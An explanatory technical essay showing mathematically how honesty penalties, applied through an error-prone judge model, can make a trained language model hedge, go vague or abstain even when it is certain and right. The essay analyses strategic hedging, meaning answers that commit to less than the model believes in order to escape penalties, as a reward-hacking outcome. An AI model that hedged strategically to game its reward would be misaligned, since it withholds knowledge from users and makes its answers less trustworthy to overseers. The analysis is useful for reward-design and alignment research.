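# Why asymmetric honesty penalties make vague or hedged answers reward-optimal

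## The policy, the judge and the penalty

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, something scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more likely. To encourage honesty, the score can include a penalty for any answer that a second model, the judge, classifies as false. The judge sometimes penalises true answers by mistake. If the penalty is large and cautious or vague answers escape it, the model can get more reward by giving one of those, even when it could have given a specific, correct answer.

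Suppose a model is certain of a surprising claim, and the claim is true. The judge wrongly calls claims of this kind false 30% of the time. Stating the claim earns 1 if the judge lets it through and −4 if the judge does not, while "I don't know" earns 0. On average, stating the claim earns

$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-4) = -0.5,$$

so silence pays better by half a point. More knowledge would not help, since the model is already certain and already right. The loss comes from the judge's errors and from the price on them. With the same judge and a penalty of 1, the claim would earn 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and beat silence.

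The model in training is usually called the policy because it is treated as a rule for choosing answers. The judge is the model or program whose verdict on an answer sets the reward. A flag is a verdict that an answer is false or dishonest, and it triggers the penalty. A plain claim is a specific statement made without qualification. A hedge is any answer that commits to less than the model believes. It can be a qualified, vaguer or shorter answer, or an abstention ("I don't know", or declining to answer). Six quantities describe the situation.

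| Quantity | Meaning | In the case above |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate, α | Share of true, plainly stated claims that the judge flags | 0.3 |
| Missed-lie rate, m | Share of false claims that the judge fails to flag | No effect, as the model is certain and right |
| Penalty, λ | A flagged answer earns −λ, where an unflagged plain claim earns 1 | 4 |
| Flag cost, C | What a flag takes away in total, 1 + λ | 5 |
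| Hedge pay, h | Reward for a hedged answer, on the same scale | 0 |
| Credence, q | Probability that the model gives to its claim being true | 1 |

The −0.5 is an expected reward, which is the sum of each possible reward multiplied by its probability. Reinforcement learning pushes a policy toward answers with a higher expected reward, whatever the designer meant the reward to measure.

### Why a model does the judging, and how it errs

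A simple program can score arithmetic by comparing the answer with a key, and code by running it against tests. A long answer about history or current politics has no key. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies language models as judges for answers that a simple program can't check. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a reward for long factual answers in which a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, splits the answer into atomic claims, meaning single statements that can be true or false by themselves, and then verifies each one.

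A judge of this kind can flag a true claim (a false positive) or pass a false one (a missed lie). The literature on answer checkers uses "positive" in the opposite sense, to mean that the checker accepts an answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, and *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, both call the rejection of a correct answer a false negative. Here the judge detects falsehoods, as a medical test detects disease, so a false positive in the figures below means a flag on a true claim.

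A 30% rate of wrongful rejection may be too high as an average, since judges often err more by accepting wrong answers. In *SLMJury*, roughly 60–65% of the three best judges' errors were of this kind. Gupta and Joshi cite a language-model judge that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on a set of competition mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones. But an average over all claims can hide a much higher rate on unusual ones. Gupta and Joshi also report that one judge, working without a reference answer, wrongly rejected 49.0% of correct responses on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest quarter. Hard problems differ somewhat from surprising facts, but in both cases the judge has little evidence to use.

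The direction of the bias also depends on which model is the judge. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), two judges labelled the same sample of sentences as factual or counterfactual. DeepSeek labelled 44.7% of the counterfactual sentences as factual, while Kimi labelled 44.4% of the factual sentences as counterfactual.

Accusations of lying can be wrong. In *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, Nik Khah (2026) built a two-option game in which a reporter announces the payouts, and gave language models an independently verified record of one round. That record was enough to settle whether the reporter was honest. A 72-billion-parameter model still called an honest reporter a liar 38% of the time when nothing in the game had changed, and 58% of the time when the payouts had changed. A 70-billion-parameter model from another family did so 26%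 and 48% of the time. This is a toy game and the models were not scoring a training run, but as in the opening case, an honest report was harder to clear when something unexpected had happened.

The same pattern appears outside the laboratory when models are asked about recent news. In January 2026 the United States captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later the magazine Wired asked ChatGPT about it, and the reply began "That didn't happen." The Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, got a correct answer to the same question two days after the attack, once ChatGPT had searched the web. The center's article, CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), attributes the failure to inconsistent decisions about when to search. ChatGPT was answering a user here, but a model judging another model's answers would confidently flag a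 true report of the capture as false if it lacked the same information.

Some false positives are arguable. In *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) calibrated an AI judge of factual claims against professional fact-checkers and found that it tended to reject claims the experts accepted. A senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 of these disputed flags and found that 60% were correct or pointed to a real ambiguity, such as a statement that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired when some remained. The experts agreed only moderately with one another, mostly because they differed on how strictly to read a claim. So α partly measures the judge's strictness. Under a strict judge, a policy loses reward for loosely worded truths as well as for truths outside the judge's knowledge.

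Longer answers are more likely to be wrongly penalized. The answers that Wilde and colleagues tested contained between 11 and 19 checkable claims on average, depending on the model. If a judge wrongly flags 2.5% of true claims, independently of one another, and penalizes the whole answer for a single flag, an answer with 14 true claims has about a 30% chance of being penalized.

### What makes the penalty asymmetric

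The penalty exists for a good reason. Under ordinary exam grading a right answer earns 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, so a guess can never lose. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, found right-or-wrong grading in nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, and argued that it rewards bluffing. Their proposal is to state a confidence target t in the question and to charge t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. A model whose answer has probability p of being right then expects

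$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. A penalty of 4 corresponds to a target of 80%. Kalai and colleagues had tests in mind, but similar penalties have a place in training too: *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) trained models on logic puzzles with penalties ranging from 0 to 20.

The calculation assumes a grader that recognises right answers. Without that assumption, we get the opening case, where the model is 100% sure of its claim but the claim passes only 70% of the time. The model gets the same rewards as if it were 70% sure and faced a perfect grader, and 70% is below the 80% target.

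The asymmetry has two parts. Compared with silence, a plain claim can gain 1 but can lose 4, and the judge seldom flags hedges. If it penalized "I don't know" and "it may be the case that" as often as plain claims, hedging would offer no protection. Before the judge sees any claims, the *NewsBench* pipeline, for example, discards those too vague to verify. That rule is sensible for a benchmark, but in a training reward it would let a sufficiently vague sentence escape the penalty.

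A model can also raise its reward by leaving things out. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) describes how a model rewarded for factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that are true, learns to give much shorter and less detailed answers. An answer with a single correct claim gets the same score as one with fifty claims, all correct, and is far easier to produce.

### Honest and strategic hedging

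Hedging is often what a reader should want. Here, "what the model believes" means its best answer, which it may hold with high or low credence. If its credence is 0.6 and it includes "probably", the hedge is honest because it reflects real doubt. If its credence is 0.99 and it includes "probably" because the word lowers the risk of a flag, the hedge is strategic and hides knowledge. The two answers can be worded identically, so telling them apart requires measuring the model's credence.

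*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives a rough measure of how well a model's wording matches its internal confidence. It estimates confidence by asking the same question repeatedly and checking how often the answers conflict, then compares that estimate with how decisive the wording sounds to a reader. A perfect match scores 1, and both too much and too little hedging lower the score. Current leading models typically score 0.5 to 0.7. Because wording and confidence are already only loosely connected, a mismatch alone is weak evidence of strategic hedging. If the hedging is strategic, the mismatch should lean toward caution and grow with the penalty.

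Models can also be trained to hedge honestly. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) estimates the model's confidence in each assertion and attaches a phrase from a fixed scale. For instance, a confidence between 0.1 and 0.2 becomes "almost impossible". The phrase depends on the estimate, not on the risk of a flag.

Without that kind of training, a hedge is only weak evidence that an answer is wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), answers in which models hedged unprompted were wrong 64.0% of the time, against 40.2% for answers without a hedge, and three quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge. Strategic hedging would weaken this signal further, because the model would also hedge claims it is confident in.

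### Why the policy need not know about the judge

A policy can learn to hedge strategically, as if it expected a flag and were avoiding it, without reasoning about the judge. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common training algorithm introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), shows why. For each question, GRPO samples a group of answers from the policy and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. It then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

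In the opening case, a group of twenty answers might contain ten that state the claim and ten that say "I don't know". Of the ten claims, seven pass and earn 1, and three are flagged and earn −4. The rewards add up to −5, so the group's average is −0.25. Each claim that passed is 1.25 above the average, each "I don't know" is 0.25 above it, and each flagged claim is 3.75 below it. Training therefore reinforces seven of the ten claims, each more strongly than any abstention. But the total for the claims is 7 × 1.25 − 3 × 3.75 = −2.5, and the total for the abstentions is +2.5, so the net effect is to push the model toward abstaining.

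If the judge always gives a particular claim the same verdict, the averaging takes place across questions instead of within one group, and the sum per question comes out the same. (The original algorithm also divides by the spread of rewards in the group. This sketch leaves that step out, and including it can move the point at which the hedge wins.)

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) derives the general result for a choice between two kinds of answer. On each question, the expected update favors the kind with the higher expected reward, as long as the samples contain both. One of the paper's experiments uses school mathematics problems, where "I don't know" earns a guaranteed reward and an attempted solution earns a reward only if it matches the key. The risk in that experiment comes from the model's own mistakes, while in the opening case it comes from the judge's. The update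 depends only on the rewards, so it treats both cases the same way.

"The policy expects a flag" is shorthand for saying that, on similar questions in the past, the judge flagged plain claims often enough to bring their average reward below that of the hedge. A model that writes out its reasoning may start to mention the judge, but the incentive exists whether or not it does. Gupta and Joshi describe a much stranger adaptation with the same cause, in which policies trained against a checker that rejected answers in English began answering in Chinese.

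## The point at which hedging pays more than a true claim

Training favors whichever kind of answer gets more reward on average, so the switch from plain claims to hedges happens where the two averages are equal. If the judge never errs, that point depends only on the penalty, the reward for hedging and the model's credence. Judge errors shift the point, and when the penalty is large, a modest false-positive rate can make hedging get more reward than a plain claim even when the model is certain.

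### A judge that never errs

Suppose the judge flags every false claim and no true ones, and "I don't know" earns 0. A model with credence q in its claim expects to earn 1 with probability q and to lose λ with probability 1 − q. On average the claim earns

$$q - (1-q)\lambda,$$

which is above zero exactly when

$$q > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

A penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 0.5, a penalty of 4 at 0.8, a penalty of 9 at 0.9 and a penalty of 19 at 0.95. The threshold gets closer to 1 as the penalty grows but never reaches it. So with a perfect judge, no penalty makes hedging score higher than a true claim for a model that is certain and right.

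The literature contains both low and high thresholds. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes TruthRL, a training method that gives a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error, so the threshold is one half. *Honesty over Accuracy* gives the threshold as λ/(1+λ), where λ is the penalty for an error, and suggests a penalty of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis. A penalty of 100 requires a credence of about 99%.

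Answering below the threshold gets expensive quickly. Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, scored commercial question-answering systems with a penalty of 4. Their baseline, a GPT-5.4 model with no documents to consult, declined 16% of the questions and was right on 34% of the ones it answered. It averaged −1.93 points per question, where declining everything would have scored 0. (The prompts didn't mention the scoring rule, so this measures the model's ordinary habits.)

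The rule is much older than language models. It comes from work on machines that read printed characters and can reject an unclear one instead of guessing. Chow treated character recognition as a decision problem in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (1957), then described the best rule for rejecting in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a modern version, under which a classifier should predict a class only when its probability exceeds 1 − c, if an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of c.

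To get from Chow's costs to the rewards used here, measure each outcome by how far it falls short of the best one. A flagged claim falls short of an unflagged one by the flag cost, C = 1 + λ, and "I don't know" falls short by 1. Silence therefore costs 1/C as much as an error, and 1 − 1/C is the same number as λ/(1+λ). If the hedge earns h instead of 0, it falls short by only 1 − h, and the threshold becomes

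$$1 - \frac{1-h}{C}.$$

With a penalty of 4 and a hedge that earns half the full reward, this threshold is 0.9 instead of 0.8. The fraction (1 − h)/C, which is the reward lost by hedging divided by the reward lost to a flag, appears in every formula below.

A model does not need a precise credence to follow Chow's rule. With c = 0.2, it makes the same decision at 0.88 as at 0.96, because both are above 0.8.

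Kalai and colleagues apply the same rule in reverse in their proposed confidence targets, deriving the penalty t/(1 − t) from the threshold t. Their examples correctly pair t = 0.5 with a penalty of 1 and t = 0.9 with a penalty of 9, but they also pair t = 0.75 with a penalty of 2. The formula gives 0.75/0.25 = 3, the figure in the United Nations University article *Why AI Keeps Making Up Facts*. A penalty of 2 would set the threshold at 67%. In a later version of the argument, Kalai and colleagues call error penalties the "classic approach" and say that one of their additions is to state the penalty in the question, which they call an "open rubric".

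The same rule appears in other papers on a different scale. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), a correct answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong one loses τ and an abstention earns 0, so an answer with probability p of being right earns p − τ on average. At τ = 0.85, a correct answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85. Dividing both by 0.15 gives a reward of 1 and a penalty of about 5.7, and leaves the threshold at 0.85.

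### A judge that makes mistakes

Now let the judge flag a share α of true claims and miss a share m of false ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an answer checker with two fixed error rates of this kind, and Gupta and Joshi adopt the same model.

A plain claim can draw a flag in two ways. It can be true and wrongly flagged, which has probability qα, or false and caught, which has probability (1 − q)(1 − m). The total probability of a flag is

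$$f = q\alpha + (1-q)(1-m).$$

The claim earns 1 if it escapes the flag and −λ if it doesn't, so its average reward is

$$(1-f) - \lambda f = 1 - Cf.$$

The hedge earns h. It wins when 1 − Cf is less than h, or in other words when

$$f > \frac{1-h}{C}.$$

The right-hand side is the break-even flag rate, which is 20% when the penalty is 4 and a hedge gets zero reward. A plain claim has a higher expected reward than a hedge if the judge flags it less often than that. A flag lowers the reward by the same amount whether the model or the judge made the mistake.

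If a model is 85% sure of its claim, and a judge flags one true claim in ten and misses one false claim in ten, the chance of a wrongful flag is 0.85 × 0.1 = 0.085 and the chance of a deserved one is 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.135. The total chance of a flag is 22%, so the claim earns 1 − 5 × 0.22 = −0.1 on average, and the model is better off saying "I don't know". A perfect judge would flag the claim only 15% of the time, and it would earn +0.25 on average.

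Rearranging the formula shows what the errors do to the value of being sure. The chance that a claim passes is

$$1 - f = m + (1-m-\alpha)\,q,$$

a straight line in q. With a perfect judge the line runs from 0, for a claim that is certainly false, to 1, for one that is certainly true. With α = m = 0.1 it runs from 0.1 to 0.9. Cai and colleagues prove the same linear relation between the true reward and the average noisy reward, and *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) derives it for classifiers trained on mislabeled data. The thresholds below apply this known error model to a choice that includes a paid hedge. Except where a paper is named, they are derivations from the model and not published results.

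### A claim the model is certain of

At q = 1 only wrongful flags remain, so f = α and the missed-lie rate drops out. The hedge wins when

$$\alpha > \frac{1-h}{C}.$$

| Penalty, λ | Flag cost, C | Critical α when a hedge earns 0 | Critical α when a hedge earns 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 9 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 19 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

The opening case, with α = 0.3 and λ = 4, is over the limit of 0.2.

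As long as the judge flags false claims more often than true ones, a claim is least likely to be flagged when the model is certain of it. So once α, the rate at which the judge flags true claims, is above the critical value, no plain claim is worth making at any credence. Under a perfect judge, raising the penalty discourages only the claims that the model doubts, but under an imperfect judge, a high enough penalty discourages every claim, and that penalty may look reasonable. At the penalty of 100 suggested for medical diagnosis, the critical α is just under 1%. If a judge wrongly flagged 2% of true medical statements, silence would be the best policy even for a model that knew the correct answer to every medical question.

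A designer who has measured α can turn the formula around to find the largest penalty that leaves certain claims worth making:

$$\lambda_{\text{crit}} = \frac{1-h}{\alpha} - 1.$$

| False-positive rate, α | Critical penalty when a hedge earns 0 | Critical penalty when a hedge earns 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 49 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 0.7 |

An average α can be misleading. The judge discussed earlier wrongly rejected 49.0% of correct responses on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest quarter. Its critical penalty is therefore about 1.04 on the hardest quarter and about 166 on the easiest. A penalty of 4 would lead a model to answer all the easy problems and none of the hard ones, even if it had solved both.

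A hedge can also be the better choice when flagged answers lose nothing. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models to answer short factual questions, with a reward of 1 for an answer the grader accepted, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for an answer it rejected. That corresponds to λ = 0, C = 1 and h = 0.5. The critical α is 0.5, the same as in a scheme with rewards of +1, 0 and −1, because doubling each of Yue and Vance's rewards and subtracting 1 gives that scheme.

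Sometimes a designer flags true claims on purpose. Do Rosario and colleagues included 18 questions whose answers were missing from the documents that the systems could search. A system that answered one of these lost 4 points even if the answer was correct, because these products are supposed to answer only from the customer's files. Google's system answered in 53 of 54 such trials, and 33 of those answers were factually correct. On those questions α is 1 by design, and a model trained on the score would learn to decline them even when it could answer them correctly. If the model couldn't distinguish them from the other questions, they would raise the false-positive rate on all questions.

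### The credence needed to speak

Most claims are less than certain. To find the credence at which speaking and hedging pay the same, write the flag probability as

$$f = (1-m) - q\,(1-m-\alpha),$$

set it equal to the break-even rate (1 − h)/C, and solve for q. The result is

$$q^* = \frac{1-m-\dfrac{1-h}{C}}{1-m-\alpha}.$$

A plain claim has a higher expected reward than a hedge when q is above q*. The last step divides by 1 − m − α, which must be positive, so the judge must flag a larger share of false claims than of true ones.

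For a penalty of 4, no reward for hedging and a judge that misses 10% of false claims, the numerator is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, and the threshold depends on α. With a perfect judge, the threshold would be 0.8.

| False-positive rate, α | Credence needed to speak, q* |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 |
| 0.05 | 0.82 |
| 0.1 | 0.875 |
| 0.2 | 1.0 |

At α = 0.2, a plain claim earns the same reward as the hedge only if the policy is certain the claim is true. When α is above 0.2, q* exceeds 1, so a policy that maximizes the reward never makes a plain claim.

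A special case of this formula has been in the literature for years. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, studied classifiers trained on data in which some of the labels are flipped at random. They proved that the best classifier for the flipped labels uses a threshold of

$$\frac{\tfrac12 - m}{1-m-\alpha}$$

in the notation used here, where the best classifier for the clean labels uses one half. That is q* with λ = 1 and h = 0. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), a paper on gamma-ray astronomy, gives the principle behind it: each threshold on clean labels corresponds to exactly one threshold on noisy labels.

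The denominator, 1 − m − α, is called the Youden index in statistics. Gupta and Joshi use it to describe how much of the training signal remains despite a checker's errors. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags true and false claims equally often. At 0, the model's credence doesn't affect its reward, so there is no threshold, and either all plain claims beat the hedge or none do.

Below 0, a model gets less reward the more likely its claim is to be true. For example, a judge without information about Maduro's capture might flag a true report of it and pass a false denial. The denial would then get more reward than either the true claim or the hedge.

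### When judge errors raise the bar and when they lower it

In the table above, a judge with no false positives lowered the threshold to slightly below 0.8, and one with a 5% false-positive rate raised it to slightly above 0.8. Missed lies make plain claims more attractive, and wrongful flags make them less attractive.

To see which effect is larger, consider 100 claims that the model holds with credence exactly 0.8, the perfect-judge threshold for a penalty of 4. Eighty are true and twenty are false. A perfect judge flags only the twenty false ones, which is the break-even rate of 20%. A judge with α = m = 0.1 flags eighteen false claims and eight true ones on average, for a total of 26. Plain claims at this credence then fall below break-even, so the threshold has to rise. If α were 0.02 instead, the judge would flag eighteen false claims and 1.6 true ones on average, for a total of 19.6,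 and the threshold would fall slightly.

In general, at the perfect-judge threshold there are λ true claims for every false one. For each false claim, then, wrongful flags add λα to the expected number of flags, and missed lies remove m. When hedges earn nothing, judge errors raise the bar exactly when

$$\lambda\alpha > m.$$

A large penalty gives false positives more weight because it raises the threshold for making a claim to a confidence level where nearly all claims are true. With λ = 19, 95% of claims at the threshold are true, so a judge would have to miss false claims at nineteen times the rate it flags true ones for the effects of the two errors to cancel.

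The same judge can therefore encourage bluffing at one penalty and silence at another. The language-model judge on competition mathematics mentioned earlier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. If those rates stayed fixed, and "I don't know" earned 0, the thresholds would be:

| Penalty, λ | Threshold with a perfect judge | Threshold with this judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
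| 2 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| 6 | 0.86 | Above 1: never speak |

At a penalty of 1, a model would gain reward by giving answers that it thought twice as likely to be wrong as right. At a penalty of 6, it would gain most by never answering. The crossover is near 2.1, and a designer might easily try penalties on both sides of it. A designer who saw the bluffing would naturally conclude that the penalty was too small and increase it, but with this judge, going from 2 to 6 overshoots completely.

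When the hedge earns something, the condition becomes

$$(\lambda+h)\,\alpha > (1-h)\,m.$$

In Yue and Vance's setup, with λ = 0 and h = 0.5, this simplifies to α > m, so q* falls whenever the judge accepts false answers more often than it rejects true ones. If the judge accepts at least half of the false answers (while still accepting true ones more often), q* drops to zero or below and every guess is worth making. Their results fit this. One of their judges, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model at its default setting, accepted 70–80% of the untrained models' answers, including many wrong ones, and the models trained with it learned to answer everything. One of those models, a version of Llama, gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 when an answer key replaced the judge.

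### Intended hedging and hedging caused by the judge

Some hedging under a penalty is what the designer intends. If the penalty is 4 and the model is 60% sure, the designer wants it to hedge, and it would do so even with a perfect judge. The hedging to worry about occurs when the model's confidence is between the perfect-judge threshold and q*. With α = m = 0.1, that range is 0.8 to 0.875, so a model that is 85% sure hedges only because the judge makes errors.

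The model's credence in that band is at least 0.8, so if its credences are accurate, at least four out of five of the claims it withholds there are correct. When the judge is lenient enough for q* to fall below the perfect-judge threshold, the band instead contains unwanted plain claims. For the mathematics judge at a penalty of 1, these are answers with a credence between 0.33 and 0.5, and more than half of them are wrong.

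How much hedging the judge causes also depends on the model's credences. A model that is often 80–90% sure will start to hedge more as soon as α begins to rise. One that is nearly always 99% sure will hardly change until α is close to the critical value, and then it will switch to hedging all at once. With a penalty of 4 and m = 0.1, the threshold is 0.986 at α = 0.19, so its claims still earn more reward than hedging. At α = 0.21, none of them do. A slightly stricter judge, or slightly more surprising questions, could therefore move a confident model from nearly always making claims to never making them.

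### Deducting a penalty from the task reward

So far, a flagged answer has earned −λ in place of the reward of 1. Many designs instead keep the task reward and subtract a separate penalty D if the judge flags the answer. A plain claim then earns 1 − D when flagged and 1 otherwise, or 1 − Df on average. This is the same model with C = D, so all the formulas still apply.

A penalty of 4 that replaces the reward, which gives C = 5, is easy to confuse with a deduction of 4, which gives C = 4. For a hedge that earns nothing, the first design has a critical α of 0.2 and a perfect-judge threshold of 0.8, while the second has a critical α of 0.25 and a threshold of 0.75.

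If the deduction is less than 1 and a hedge earns nothing, hedging never wins, because even a flagged true claim earns more than zero. But hedges often earn a lot from a separate task reward. A grader that scores helpfulness may barely lower the score for an added "probably". If a hedge earns h = 0.9, a deduction of 1 makes hedging better once the judge flags more than 10% of true claims. A deduction of 5 lowers that threshold to 2%.

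The equivalence assumes that the task reward doesn't depend on whether the claim is true. If a false claim also fails the task, it loses more reward than a true claim that gets the same flag, and q* changes. The critical α stays the same for a model that is certain of its claims, since those claims never fail the task.

### What the formulas assume

The calculation compares average rewards and ignores their spread. Actual training algorithms do not follow the average exactly, and learners can miss the threshold for other reasons.

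The formula also assumes that the model's credence is accurate. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) frames answering or abstaining as the same choice between expected payoffs, and notes that its calculation uses the model's stated belief, which may differ from its real chance of being right. The reward, though, depends on the real chance. If a model is right 70% of the time when its credence is 0.9, the expected reward for its plain claims is the formula's value at q = 0.7. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* makes the related point that its own scoring rule rewards abstaining at the right moment but doesn't ensure that the model can identify that moment.

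The error rates are harder to estimate. Cai and colleagues assume that they are the same for every question and answer, but acknowledge that real checkers violate this assumption, for example when a particular phrase makes a wrong answer more likely to pass. Applying the formulas to one kind of claim at a time reduces this problem, but α may still vary with credence. The facts a model is most sure of are often widely known, and the judge probably knows them too, so α for those claims could be well below the average. Surprising truths are the exception, and the formulas give the least favorable results for them.

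Natarajan and colleagues assume that the learner knows the error rates, though they add that in practice one can tune a single parameter instead. A reinforcement learning policy can be trained without them, because its rewards already reflect them. But the designer needs to know the rates for the judge in use, because replacing the judge moves the threshold even if the penalty stays the same.

The hedge reward h is also an average, so it must include the penalties for any hedges the judge flags. For example, if "I don't know" earns 0 but the judge flags it 5% of the time at a penalty of 4, its average reward is −0.2, and the critical α for plain claims rises from 0.2 to 0.24.

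Finally, each answer here contains one claim, and the hedge has one form. Answers with more claims reach the limit sooner. The earlier answer with 14 true claims has about a 30% chance of a penalty, which is over the 20% limit for a penalty of 4, although each claim alone would be well under it.

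## Qualified, vague and silent answers compared

The formulas so far gave the model one alternative to a plain claim, but in practice it has several. A model that is certain a city opened its first tram line in 1887 can write "in 1887", "probably in 1887", "in the 1880s" or "I don't know". Each successive answer tells the reader less and is less likely to be flagged. Training favors the answer that best balances usefulness to the reader against the risk of a flag, which is not necessarily "I don't know".

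### The price of a step down

Give each kind of answer a value v, which is its reward when the judge lets it through, and a flag rate f. If a flag takes the same amount C from every answer, an answer earns v − Cf on average. A more cautious answer b then earns more than a bolder answer a when

$$C > \frac{v_a - v_b}{f_a - f_b},$$

where the right-hand side is the value lost divided by the flag risk avoided. The table uses invented numbers for a model that is certain of its claim and right.

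| Answer | Value | Flag rate | Flag cost above which the next answer down earns more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 15% | 1.1 |
| Qualified | 0.9 | 6% | 6 |
| Vague | 0.6 | 1% | 30 |
| Abstention | 0.3 | 0% | – |

Adding "probably" lowers the score before flags by 0.1 and avoids nine flags per hundred answers, so it raises the expected reward when C, the points lost per flag, exceeds 0.1/0.09, or about 1.1. Since C is 1 + λ, a penalty λ of 0.2 is enough. Going from qualified to vague lowers the score by 0.3 and avoids five flags per hundred, which raises the expected reward when C is above 6. Going from vague to silent lowers it by another 0.3 but avoids only one flag per hundred, so C must be above 30. At a penalty of 4, the expected rewards for the unqualified, qualified, vague and silent answers are 0.25, 0.6, 0.55 and 0.3. At a penalty of 9, they are −0.5, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3, so the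 vague answer is best.

A designer who watches only for "I don't know" would miss most of the shift away from plain claims. If silence were the only alternative, the plain claim would earn the most reward up to a flag penalty of 0.7/0.15, or about 4.7. When the model can also add a qualifier at little loss of reward, the plain claim stops being the best option at 1.1. Cutting the reward for silence from 0.3 to 0 moves the switch to silence from 30 to 60 and leaves the other two switches where they were, so the model stays vague over a wider range of penalties.

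An intermediate answer can also be suboptimal at every penalty. If the vague answer were worth 0.35 instead of 0.6, switching to it from the qualified answer would increase reward only if the flag penalty exceeded 11, while switching straight to silence would do so at any penalty above 10. The policy would therefore never choose the vague answer.

The formula is exact when the penalty is a separate deduction. If a flagged answer instead earns −λ in place of its reward, a flag takes slightly less from a hedge than from a plain claim, because the hedge's reward was smaller. The best answer then changes at penalties of 1.04, 6.04 and 30.4, close to the formula's results. The rewards assigned to each kind of answer matter more, and a judge that marks hedges down would raise the penalty needed for the first switch in particular.

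### Why a vaguer statement is safer

"In the 1880s" is true whenever "in 1887" is true, and also for nine other years. A vaguer statement is therefore always at least as likely to be true as a specific one that implies it. An essay Mandelkern co-wrote gives the example of guessing the Republican nominee, where "Trump" is more informative but "Trump or DeSantis" is more likely to be right.

A model that is certain the tram opened in 1887 can still benefit from being vague, because a vague statement gives the judge less to contradict. Both "in 1887" and "in the 1880s" are true, but a judge that mistakenly dates the opening to 1886 would flag the first and pass the second, since the 1880s include both years.

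A judge that looks for evidence may find a page that mentions the tram but not the year. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* that VeriScore, a widely used checker that compares each claim with web search results, gives a true claim without retrieved support the same label as a false one. When they rechecked biographical claims against the person's Wikipedia article, it supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. Shorter sources often leave out exact details.

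Unlike a vague answer, an answer qualified with "probably" still gives the year, so a judge that takes 1886 to be correct can still object to it. The qualifier protects the answer only if the judge accepts it as a fair expression of doubt. This is why the qualified answer in the table has a higher flag rate than the vague one.

Psychologists have studied the same choice in people, calling it grain size. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Yaniv and Foster (1995) asked participants to rank estimates by preference. The rankings fitted a model in which accuracy and informativeness each add to an estimate's appeal. They give the example of a forecast that inflation will be between 0% and 80%, which will almost certainly come true but is useless.

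Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002), in *Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, measured the trade-off between precision and accuracy. Forty students answered 40 questions about quantities twice, once with a narrow range or exact figure and once with a range about five times as wide on average. For example, they dated the fall of the Berlin Wall to within two years and then to within ten. The narrow answers were right 32% of the time and the wide ones 75%. The students then chose which of the two they would give as an expert witness before a government committee, and picked the wide one 59% of the time. Only 21% of the narrow answers they gave up were right, compared with 50% of those they kept.

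 They went vague, in other words, where a precise answer was likely to be wrong.

In a further experiment, Goldsmith and colleagues set explicit payoffs. A wrong answer lost 1 shekel and a correct wide answer earned 1, while a correct narrow answer earned 2 for half of the questions and 5 for the other half. If p is the chance that the narrow answer is right and P the chance that the wide one is, the wide answer earns 2P − 1 on average, and the narrow answer earns 3p − 1 at the low rate and 6p − 1 at the high rate. The narrow answer therefore earns more when p/P is above two thirds at the low rate, or above one third at the high rate. With the accuracies of the first experiment, p/P is 0.32/0.75, or about 0.43, so the wide answer would earn more at the low rate and the narrow one at the high rate.

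A faulty examiner would have the same effect as doubt. If a student knew every answer but the examiner rejected 40% of correct narrow answers and no wide ones, p/P would be 0.6, and the student would earn more by being vague at the low rate.

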